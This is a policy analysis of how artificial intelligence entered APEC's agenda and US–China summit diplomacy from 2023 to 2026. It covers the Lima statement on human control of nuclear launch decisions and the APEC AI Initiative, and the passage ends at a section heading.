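# APEC, Artificial Intelligence and US–China Summit Diplomacy, 2023–2026

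## What APEC is and how AI entered its work

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific whose leaders meet once a year to talk about trade and growth. It began in 1989 as an informal dialogue group of twelve, and its members now include the United States, China, Japan and Russia. APEC makes no treaties, but it has developed a programme on the digital economy and, since 2025, one on artificial intelligence (AI). The yearly summit also gives the presidents of the United States and China an occasion to meet. They met at or near every summit from 2023 to 2026, and AI was a recurring subject.

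APEC calls its members "economies", not countries. The official reason, given in APEC's *What is Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation?*, is that members deal with one another as economic entities. The word is also diplomatically useful because it lets Hong Kong and Taiwan (which takes part as "Chinese Taipei") sit beside China. All three joined at the same meeting in November 1991.

APEC has had a small permanent secretariat in Singapore since 1993. Members contribute a total of $5 million a year, which, according to APEC's *How we work*, has to cover projects as well as the secretariat. Each year one economy hosts the summit, formally the Leaders' Meeting, and the main meetings of ministers and officials. The host has much of the influence over the agenda. It chooses the year's theme and, as APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, nominates the chair of the senior officials. The United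 States hosted in 2023, Peru in 2024, South Korea in 2025 and China in 2026. Between summits, the senior officials steer four committees and many working groups, which do most of the practical work of research, training and sharing what has worked in their own economies.

### What consensus does to a text

APEC members decide by consensus, each with an equal say, and voluntarily carry out what they have agreed. The leaders' declaration, which all 21 economies adopt at the summit, is likewise not binding. Officials still fight over its wording, and any one economy can block a phrase.

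In 2018, APEC leaders met in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, and failed to agree on a declaration for the first time in 29 years of meetings. According to VOA's *APEC Ends Without Communique as China, US Differ* (2018), the United States wanted strong language against unfair trade practices, meaning China's, while China wanted the leaders to oppose protectionism and unilateralism, meaning America's. The host issued a chair's statement instead. Alan Bollard, then head of the secretariat, said afterwards that leaders had agreed on almost everything and that the differences were "around some adjectives on how we characterised trade", as the South China Morning Post reported in *No resolution, no problem*. He seems to have meant this as reassurance, but it also means that disagreement over a few adjectives can be enough to block a declaration.

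Sometimes leaders leave a disputed matter out of the declaration. The declarations of 2023 and 2024 both affirmed a rules-based trading system with the World Trade Organization (WTO) "at its core". Neither the WTO nor the multilateral trading system appeared in the 2025 or 2026 declaration, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year*. Yet Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told reporters in Shenzhen that she had stressed the need to take an active part in reforming the WTO. An omission from an APEC text is therefore hard to interpret, since it may mean that nobody raised the matter or that twenty economies wanted to include it and one did not.

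### Why the two presidents meet there

APEC mostly offers Washington and Beijing a scheduled occasion to meet. It names its hosts years ahead (the 2024 declaration listed those for 2025, 2026, 2027 and 2030), so both governments can plan for a known week. It also gives both presidents a reason to travel that does not look like a concession, because they are attending a meeting of 21 economies rather than visiting a rival.

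The United States and China then hold their own talks in a sideline meeting, a bilateral meeting that takes place during or next to the summit but is not part of APEC's proceedings. The consensus rule does not apply, and the other 19 economies do not set the agenda or approve the results. The two governments do not have to agree on what happened. Each can publish its own account of the meeting, called a readout, and the two readouts may differ in what they include and omit.

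The arrangement also lets the presidents discuss matters that APEC does not handle, such as nuclear weapons and export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. The export controls that matter most between the United States and China are American rules that keep advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers and Chinese restrictions on foreign sales of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

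APEC summits do not always bring the US and Chinese presidents together. In 2018 Donald Trump sent Vice President Mike Pence to Port Moresby in his place. Pence exchanged criticism with Xi Jinping in speeches and reported two "candid" conversations with him. APEC held no summit in 2019; its register of leaders' texts goes from the 26th meeting in 2018 to the 27th in 2020. A sideline meeting can also overshadow the summit. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, judged that a meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin "stole the limelight" at a summit that had "more pomp and circumstance than substance".

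### The digital programme

AI came into APEC's work through an older programme on the internet, data and online trade. An early part of that programme, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system, which leaders endorsed in 2011, shows how a forum without binding rules can still produce something enforceable. APEC's *About CBPRs* describes the system as voluntary and "accountability-based": a company that wants to move personal data between member economies gets a certificate that it protects the data properly.

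An economy has to join the CBPR System before its companies can. It files a notice of intent and explains how its own authorities could enforce each of the system's requirements. An APEC panel then reports on whether the economy has met the conditions. APEC's *Template Notice of Intent to Participate in the CBPR System* (2022) sets out this procedure.

Under APEC's *CBPR Policies, Rules and Guidelines*, the company then adopts privacy policies and practices that meet the requirements for all the personal information it sends across borders to other participating economies. It also answers a standard questionnaire. An "Accountability Agent" checks the answers against set criteria, takes further steps to verify them, and certifies the company if it passes. Under APEC's glossary for the system, the agent can be a public or private body and can settle customers' disputes itself or delegate that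 job. In South Korea the agent is the Korea Internet & Security Agency. The economies' own regulators back up the agents and have an arrangement for cooperating on enforcement.

So joining is voluntary, but the promises are enforceable once made, and this has limited membership. According to Rebecca Knight of BBB National Programs, a US self-regulation body, every APEC economy endorsed the system and an intention to join it, but only nine took part: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Chinese Taipei and the United States. China is not among them. Seven of the nine (all but Australia and Mexico) later issued the *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Declaration*, which extends the system beyond APEC.

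The broader framework was APEC's *Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap* (2017). The *Report on Attending the Fifth Meeting of the APEC Ad Hoc Steering Group on the Internet Economy*, by Chinese Taipei's National Development Council (2017), gives an unusually frank account of two days of negotiations over the draft in Ho Chi Minh City that August. Delegates from 20 economies (Canada was absent) went through the text word by word, working until eight in the evening on the first day and ten on the second. They agreed on nine of eleven "key focus areas" but could not resolve three points.

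One disagreement was over data localisation, meaning laws that make companies keep data on servers inside the country. The United States and Australia wanted the Roadmap to name it as a barrier to digital trade. China thought it did not belong in an item about general policy, and Russia found the subject too sensitive. For national security reasons, Chinese Taipei did not share the American position, but it decided to keep quiet. The United States, Japan, Australia and Mexico also wanted the Roadmap to refer to the "free" flow of information and data, but China firmly opposed the word. Finally, China and Malaysia wanted the work to start in 2018, while the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Russia wanted no timetable.

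APEC's *Draft Roadmap on Internet and Digital Economy* (2017), dated the last day of that meeting, still has the rival wordings in brackets, each with the initials of the economies behind it. The final version of 24 October makes a revealing comparison:

- The phrase on data localisation is gone, and so is the whole clause about barriers to digital trade.
- "Free" stayed in. So did a qualifier that Viet Nam and Russia had asked for, and the item now speaks of respecting "applicable domestic laws and regulations".
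- The starting date is gone. Senior officials are to monitor progress and report to ministers "periodically".
- One item had been a choice between the "development" and the "development and adoption" of government policy frameworks. "Development" won, the word that Russia, Thailand and Chinese Taipei had considered softer.

In the remaining text, members "are encouraged" to adopt policies that favour investment in digital infrastructure and to involve ministries such as agriculture and manufacturing in digital policy. They should also cooperate on regulation and technical standards, support research and investment in new digital technologies, work with companies and universities on security, and narrow the digital divide between regions and between men and women. Other items cover broadband access, systems that work together, better statistics on the digital economy, and paperless customs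 and online payments. The Roadmap does not mention AI, although Chinese Taipei, for one, had approved an AI research strategy that same August. The closest item is "enabling technologies and services", which is broad enough to include AI later without an amendment.

Members also disagreed about who should oversee the Roadmap. China proposed keeping the temporary drafting group for two more years, while the United States preferred to hand the work to existing groups, such as the one on electronic commerce. In 2018 senior officials agreed to create a Digital Economy Steering Group, which APEC's *Action Agenda for the Digital Economy* (2018) describes as the Roadmap's new "governance mechanism". The document was published as an annex to the chair's statement, so the digital work continued in a year when leaders could not agree about trade and issued no declaration. The new group was a restructured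 version of the electronic commerce group. According to *APEC 2019 Policy Outcomes for the Digital Economy*, members settled its terms of reference in 2019 and assigned it the Roadmap for 2020. This looks like a compromise that gave China a dedicated body and spared the United States an additional one.

This work falls under two more general documents, the Putrajaya Vision and the Aotearoa Plan of Action. In 1994 APEC set a goal of free and open trade by 2010 for industrialised members and 2020 for developing ones. When the 2020 deadline arrived, leaders adopted the Putrajaya Vision 2040, which sets the goal of an "open, dynamic, resilient and peaceful Asia-Pacific community" by 2040. It lists three "economic drivers": trade and investment, innovation and digitalisation, and sustainable, inclusive growth. The Aotearoa Plan of Action, adopted under New Zealand's chairmanship in November 2021,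 sets out individual and collective actions for carrying out the Vision. Its digital actions again cover infrastructure, skills, the digital divide and data flows. Neither document includes penalties for economies that fail to act.

In 2017 China opposed describing data flows as "free", and the word did not last in the leaders' own texts. It is absent from the data-flow wording of the 2023 and 2024 declarations, which both have leaders cooperating on "facilitating the flow of data", and from that of APEC's *Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), which uses almost the same phrase with "across borders" added.

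### AI in the declarations of 2023 and 2024

At the APEC leaders' retreat in San Francisco in November 2023, President Joe Biden told the others that technology would change more in the next ten years than in the last fifty, and referred to his sideline conversation with Xi about AI, according to APEC's *Asia Pacific Leaders United in Building Inclusive Resilient Sustainable Economies*. But APEC's *Golden Gate Declaration* (2023), which the leaders adopted at that summit, does not use the term. APEC's *Machu Picchu Declaration* (2024) uses it a year later, in one sentence of a long paragraph on digital transformation.

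| | Golden Gate, 2023 | Machu Picchu, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology named | "digital technology"; "emerging technologies" | "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" |
| Benefits | "unlock the full potential"; "equitably share its benefits" | "driving innovation, promoting sustainable economic growth", changing daily life |
| Risks | "mitigate risks" | none |
| Governance | "a continued international discussion on governance for digital technology" | none |
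| What leaders do | "explore" a joint policy response; "promote" cooperation; "welcome" discussion | "recognize the potential" |

The 2024 leaders' declaration makes a narrow advance on the 2023 text by naming AI, which was necessary before officials could build a programme on it. NCAPEC's *2024 APEC Leaders Week Readout* (2024), from a US business association that follows the forum, lists AI's growing prominence in APEC statements first among its takeaways from Lima. But the declaration's sentence on AI mentions only its benefits. The 2023 passage covers risks and governance, though under a term so broad that it includes online shopping as well as AI. The paragraph around the 2024 sentence does call for a "safer" digital ecosystem, a word absent from the matching line of 2023, but this refers to digital services in general.

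No record shows that any economy kept the risks of AI out of the 2024 sentence, and there may have been no disagreement. Peru, the host that year, had made informal work and small business its priorities and may simply have wanted a line on growth. Neither declaration asked economies to do anything specific about AI. APEC's leaders first adopted a separate text on AI, the APEC AI Initiative, in South Korea in 2025.

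## Biden and Xi at Woodside and Lima, 2023–2024

Biden and Xi went further on AI in their sideline meetings than the APEC leaders did in their 2023 and 2024 declarations. At Woodside, south of San Francisco, in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks about AI. Officials met for those talks only once before the two leaders met again in Lima a year later, and they achieved little. In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

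### A predicted ban and an agreement to talk

Four days before the Woodside meeting, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in "the control and deployment of nuclear warheads". Their article, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, relied on two unnamed sources.

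Others expected less. The journalist Bill Bishop predicted that Beijing would use an AI working group "to complain about tech controls", according to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*. Matt Murray, the US ambassador to APEC, did not expect an agreement on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). Experts found the word "ban" odd, since neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding restriction. A ban on autonomous weapons might have changed little, because China tends to apply the term "autonomous weapons" only to weapons that people can neither oversee nor shut off once in action.

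The presidents announced no ban. Biden told reporters that the two sides would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues", and he did not link this to nuclear weapons. The newspaper's sources may still have had some basis for their account. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the nuclear statement of November 2024 took more than a year to negotiate. If that is right, officials were already working on the subject around the time of Woodside.

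The leaders issued no joint statement, Good Morning America reported, so each government described the agreement in its own readout. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says they agreed to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation" in several areas, including government talks on AI. The Chinese readout does not mention AI's risks or safety. Xi told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

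The readouts nearly match on military contacts. The two sides would resume high-level communication, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which covers safety at sea and in the air. Commanders responsible for the same region would speak by telephone. Only the Chinese readout includes the condition "on the basis of equality and respect".

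According to the U.S. Institute of Peace, these contacts had lapsed in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel gives an example from the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart on a line the two militaries kept for such moments, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

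### Geneva, May 2024

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the talks with them. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the White House, State and Commerce as the participating American agencies. The Chinese delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

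The governments published separate summaries. According to the American one, the United States stressed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) pointed out that Watson did not specify the misuse. According to the Chinese summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China asked for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and took "a stern stance" on American restrictions. The restrictions included controls on advanced chips and Biden's August 2023 order to limit American investment in Chinese AI. Both sides accepted that AI poses risks, but they announced no agreement.

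Four people who were there described a worse meeting to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) concluded that the two sides "expected to have different conversations". The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

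Chris McGuire gives much the same account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, though he led US–China AI policy at the NSC under Biden and so was not a neutral observer. The Chinese list of agencies also suggests that the contrast is slightly overstated, since it includes several that deal with technology, but it doesn't show whom they sent or who spoke. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the necessary technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva", and doesn't limit that criticism to the Chinese side. Still, all these accounts are consistent with a meeting in which one side wanted to talk about dangerous models and the other about chips.

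Sullivan is less critical of the Geneva talks. He concedes that they had no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

### Why there was no second round

When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, he and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. Sullivan told reporters there that they had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). The second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

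Neither government seems to have given a reason, but there are some plausible ones. Singer writes that in 2024 Washington rejected a deal to trade chips for safety promises. That left Beijing with little to gain from another meeting. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang believed in the need for cooperation but had a "considerably lower" sense of urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Then the US election intervened. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found that it was not very interested.

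According to Asia Society, the channel did not survive the change of administration because diplomats and NSC staff ran it without the backing of an institution that had both technical knowledge of advanced AI models and authority over them. This explains the silence in 2025 better than the silence in late 2024, when the same American officials were still in their jobs. Sullivan's explanation fits late 2024 better, though he was an American official blaming China for the delay.

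### The words agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met again on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Lima. Trump had just won the election, and Biden had two months left in office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

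The sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and only its place in a paragraph about AI shows what prompted it. Its literal wording applies to any machine that might decide to use them, including machines that no one would call AI.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same nuclear wording as the American text, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. It lacks the American text's sentence on military AI and its words about addressing AI risks and improving safety. About three and a half hours later, by the ministry's time stamps, a spokesperson supplied both in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), making the two governments' versions nearly the same. The quick addition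 suggests that the ministry had shortened the text rather than rejected part of it.

The fuller Chinese version includes "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The word "responsible" was a small concession. In 2023 Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had told Breaking Defense that China often resisted endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considered the word political and lacking in objective meaning.

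The nuclear wording was weaker than a promise the United States had made in 2022. With Britain and France, it had committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The State Department included this commitment in its February 2023 declaration on military AI, a non-binding text that it wanted other countries to endorse. It later removed the passage because, according to Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, it might have become "a stumbling block". By the time of the Woodside summit, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration.

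China had not done so. Its military had also not promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, noted in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024). The Lima statement therefore committed China to something new and the United States to part of what it had already promised.

### An officer with minutes to confirm

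Suppose an AI warning system reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and an officer has a few minutes to confirm. The Lima wording calls for human control over the "decision" to use nuclear weapons, and the officer's confirmation could be enough to meet it. The commitment by the United States, Britain and France also covers actions critical to informing and executing that decision, which would include the missile warning.

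| Part of the example | Lima wording | US, British and French wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI detects the attack and reports it | Left open | Requires human control and involvement, because the report informs the decision |
| AI recommends a launch | Left open | Same requirement |
| The officer confirms, having seen only the AI's report | Probably left open | Probably excluded if no human took part in producing the warning |
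| The system launches because the officer has not answered | Excluded | Excluded |
| AI transmits the order after the officer confirms | Left open | Requires human control and involvement in carrying out the decision |

The officer's confirmation is the hard case. A human made the decision in the sense that nothing would have happened without one. But if the officer had no other source of information and no time to look for one, the machine largely determined the outcome, and someone could argue that this is not human "control". A government could argue the opposite just as easily, because the statement does not define the term, set a minimum time or require a second source of warning. A government could even try to defend the automatic launch by saying that humans made the decision when they set up the rule, although that would be a very strained reading of the wording.

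The three-country commitment covers more of the process but is also vague. It does not forbid AI in warning systems, and "involvement" might mean a team checking the radar data or one person watching a screen.

The Lima wording covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It leaves open the use of AI in the sensors, analysis and communications that surround that decision, which are normally part of nuclear command and control. Summaries often make the agreement sound broader. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes it as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, and the Los Angeles Times as one to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

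The statement also includes no verification measures, such as inspections, exchanges of information or a body to hear complaints, and adding them would be difficult. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but Sullivan observes that it is harder to count algorithms and work out what each can do. A launch system that requires human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Inspectors would need access to some of each country's most secret systems.

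Even the code would not be enough to settle the officer's case, because much depends on training, what else the officer can see and whether the officer could realistically refuse. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that AI's effect on a military depends more on how the organisation uses it than on what any one model can do.

### A low bar, or a hard-won first step

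Biden and Xi arguably conceded little at Lima. Six months earlier, Scharre had called strict human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear for agreement on military AI". Joe Wang, a former State Department and NSC official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. Biden renounced only what his government had already renounced, and nobody has shown that China intended to let a machine launch its missiles. Perry World House describes an algorithm launching nuclear weapons on its own as a scenario that governments have found "relatively easy to disavow", but adds that they still have not made formal commitments to renounce it.

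Sullivan replies that "with the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". He argues that China is inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that it had to differ somewhat openly from Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Sullivan has an obvious interest in the statement's reputation, but Jenkins's account of the 2023 declaration gives him some support. Some governments balked at a promise of human control, although that promise was broader than the one in Lima.

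The statement took a long time to negotiate, but that doesn't show it was worth much. Nobody claims that it changed how either country runs its nuclear forces. Its defenders value it as a precedent, or in Sullivan's phrase to the Los Angeles Times, "a breaking of the seal". Its value as a precedent depends on what follows it, and for about eighteen months nothing did. AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* noted in 2026 that the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024.

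In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler proposed that experts from both sides now "hammer out what implementation looks like in concrete terms". Remler had taken part in the Geneva talks. He and Stokes also wanted to extend the discussion to conventional weapons, including what happens when one country's autonomous ship collides with another's, or when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target.

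Although McGuire advocates "maximum pressure" on China, he calls the Lima agreement "a sensible and important step". But he doubts that it can lead very far. He thinks nuclear use is "likely a class of one", because in no other military field would both countries willingly give up the advantages of AI. He expects agreements on AI safety to be harder still, since they would probably limit China's development of the technology. Stokes and Remler's proposal partly avoids this objection, because talking about how to tell an accident from an attack doesn't require either country to give up a weapon.

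Other assessments are similarly modest. In April 2025 Sandia National Laboratories called Lima the most significant advance in a bilateral process with modest results. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Asia Society still called it "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date", though that reflects the lack of other agreements as much as Lima's importance.

Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks in 2026. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, the only topic on which they had already seen an agreement, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Both groups were tiny, and Kimmel recruited them largely through personal contacts.

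## APEC's AI agreements in Korea and Shenzhen, 2025–2026

APEC adopted its first separate texts on AI in 2025, when South Korea hosted. The main one, the APEC AI Initiative, is a five-year programme of training, shared experience and encouragement to invest, with no binding rules. China took over the work as host in 2026. By the time the leaders met in Shenzhen that November, the term "AI" had almost disappeared from the English versions of their texts.

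### Incheon, August 2025

Ministers responsible for telecommunications and digital policy met in Incheon on 4 August 2025 for APEC's first digital and AI ministerial meeting (*Ministers Convene for First-Ever Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). In their *Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (2025), they encouraged economies to adopt AI responsibly, extend affordable internet access and share their policies. They also wanted to reduce risks "related to safety, trust, reliability and accessibility" and called for "robust policy and risk management strategies" against digital threats. They gave no examples of those threats, so the passage could apply to online fraud or to a dangerous AI model.

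The ministers also commended Korea's work on an APEC AI initiative, which it planned to finish by the end of the year. The timing suited Korea because the work programme for APEC's older digital roadmap was due to end in 2025, and the ministers agreed they needed a new approach to carry on its aims.

Korea wanted APEC to adopt some of Korea's AI policy. President Lee Jae Myung's slogan was "AI for All", which Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for All vision* (2025) explains as using technology to create opportunities for every citizen. His office also wanted to promote a "Basic AI Society" and set up a regional AI centre in Korea.

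The American message was more commercial. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke in Incheon on 5 August, two weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan. His speech, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), appeared under the heading "Accelerating American AI exports", and he said the United States meant to be "the global partner of choice". According to Digital Watch's *US urges Asia-Pacific to embrace open AI innovation over strict regulation*, he warned the other economies against copying Europe's heavily regulated model. His warning was compatible with the ministers' statement, which called for risk management but no particular law.

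### The bargaining at Gyeongju

The leaders met in Gyeongju from 31 October to 1 November. Their officials negotiated until 7:30 on the final morning, according to Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues*. Financial News' *'Gyeongju Declaration' Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025) reported that the main disagreements were over trade and investment. Trump had left early, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented him when the leaders adopted the Gyeongju Declaration.

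AI seems to have been one of the easier subjects. Financial News described the AI Initiative as the first leaders' agreement on AI within APEC. Lee's office made the broader claim that it was the first to include both the United States and China, but Biden and Xi had already agreed in Lima on wording prompted by AI, and the G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, had welcomed a set of AI principles in 2019.

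Still, AI was much more prominent than in 2024, when it received a single sentence. In APEC's *Gyeongju Declaration* (2025), the leaders endorsed the Initiative in a paragraph devoted to AI. They also mentioned AI in connection with customs and trade procedures, films and other cultural products, energy systems, and the early detection of disease. In most of these passages, they recognised AI's "potential" and encouraged economies to share what they had learned.

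### What the Initiative asks for, and who pays

APEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)* has three goals: to help economies adopt AI successfully, to build skills "at all levels", and to attract investment in the infrastructure AI needs. Under these goals it lists twelve kinds of action. The main activities are fairly ordinary:

| Activity | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| Review how ready an economy is for AI and how AI affects it | Any economy that volunteers |
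| Exchange policies, compare results and collaborate on research | Governments, companies and researchers |
| Train civil servants and bring AI tools into public services | Each economy |
| Retrain workers and teach AI basics to small companies and the public | Each economy, borrowing programmes that worked elsewhere |
| Discuss how to finance data centres, power sources and grids | Governments and private investors |
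| Run an Asia-Pacific AI Center | Korea |

The leaders set no budget for this work and no targets, such as a number of people to train. They "encouraged" APEC's existing groups to include the Initiative in their own plans "where appropriate". Two of those groups, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, are to review progress at a joint meeting each year and conduct a final review in 2030. The steering group also reports to senior officials, as it already did on the digital roadmap.

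The Initiative's only specific funding arrangement is for the Asia-Pacific AI Center, which Korea is to fund and operate independently. The centre is meant to promote training and innovation and to help economies share information. The other leaders "acknowledge" Korea's decision to set it up, alongside "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies", but this wording doesn't give the centre any special authority or oblige anyone to use it.

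Neither the ministers' statement of July 2026 nor the leaders' Shenzhen texts mention the centre. This doesn't mean Korea dropped the plan, since the centre was never going to be an APEC body and Korea can build it without the other members' approval.

### The missing word "safety"

Korea's negotiators reused several phrases from Incheon, where ministers had called "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" the key to realising the benefits of digitalisation. Three months later, the leaders omitted "safety" and promised efforts to enhance "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" in realising the benefits of AI.

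Neither that word nor "risk" appears in the Initiative. The leaders came closest when they promised to address "challenges in the rapidly evolving digital landscape" and planned to promote public awareness of "responsible use of AI". They did not mention testing models before release, reporting accidents or keeping humans in control.

Kratsios's warning against regulation suggests that the Trump administration asked for the change, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and American officials had accepted "safety" at Incheon. The drafters may also have thought that "security" and "reliability" covered the subject, although a system can be reliable and secure against hackers and still do harm. APEC's AI texts addressed risk again in 2026, mostly the risk of deliberate misuse.

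| Text | Wording on safety and risk |
|---|---|
| Incheon ministerial statement, August 2025 | "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability"; "risk management strategies" |
| APEC AI Initiative, November 2025 | "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability"; no mention of risk |
| Chengdu ministerial statement, July 2026 | "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies"; a "safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient digital environment" |
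| Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes"; "responsible approaches" |

### China's proposal for a world body

At Gyeongju Xi also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would operate outside APEC. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China suggested basing it there. Chinese leaders presented it as a place to coordinate rules for AI and to help developing countries gain access to the technology. This role would be more ambitious than that of APEC, whose members had agreed only to exchange experience and had acknowledged their "different approaches" to AI policy.

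In September 2025, before Xi brought his proposal for an AI organisation to Korea, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. Because APEC decides by consensus, US opposition left the proposed organisation little chance of an endorsement.

Neither the Gyeongju Declaration nor the AI Initiative mentions Xi's proposal. The leaders wrote that the Initiative "complements the work of appropriate specialized international organizations". Whether that includes the new body depends on who decides which organizations are appropriate.

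More surprisingly, the organisation is also absent from the main texts APEC adopted in 2026, even though China was the host. China may have judged that the Americans would refuse, or it may have preferred to recruit members elsewhere. Xi was still calling for shared governance rules and technical standards at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Ministers meeting in Chengdu six days later did not take up the call.

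### Chengdu, July 2026

China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, chaired the second Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting in Chengdu on 23 July. APEC's *Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (2026), known as the Chengdu Statement, repeats much of the Incheon programme on internet access, digital skills and data flows. It adds some new material, including support for small companies.

The ministers were more specific about harm, naming data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI. They expressed "deep concern" about the growth of scams across the region. They asked economies to exchange information and develop technology to counter these problems. These risks come mainly from criminals and careless handling of data. Like the leaders at Gyeongju, the ministers did not discuss AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

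They also encouraged economies to support open-source models, as long as developers take strong security precautions. American and Chinese preferences appear to have overlapped on this point. In Incheon, Kratsios had presented open-source innovation as part of the American approach, and APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026) quotes Li asking for "openness and connectivity to build consensus on approaches to AI".

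Another passage encourages economies to share AI knowledge and technologies voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms". These conditions protect companies and governments that do not want to hand over their technology, but they also let the more powerful economies decide how much help to give.

Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) described the result as "an action framework" and reported Li's remark that the meeting had emphasised communication and computing infrastructure. This account makes the agreement sound firmer and more focused on AI than it was. The ministers only "encourage" most of the actions in the statement, and the passages on infrastructure cover communications and energy but do not mention computing.

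The next day China hosted a separate High-Level Forum on AI. Most of its *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) covers the same topics, but the participants also committed to holding policy dialogues on AI during the plenary meetings of the Digital Economy Steering Group. This small commitment gives officials a regular place to discuss AI after the host changes, and they can check whether the dialogues took place.

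### How "AI" became "emerging technologies"

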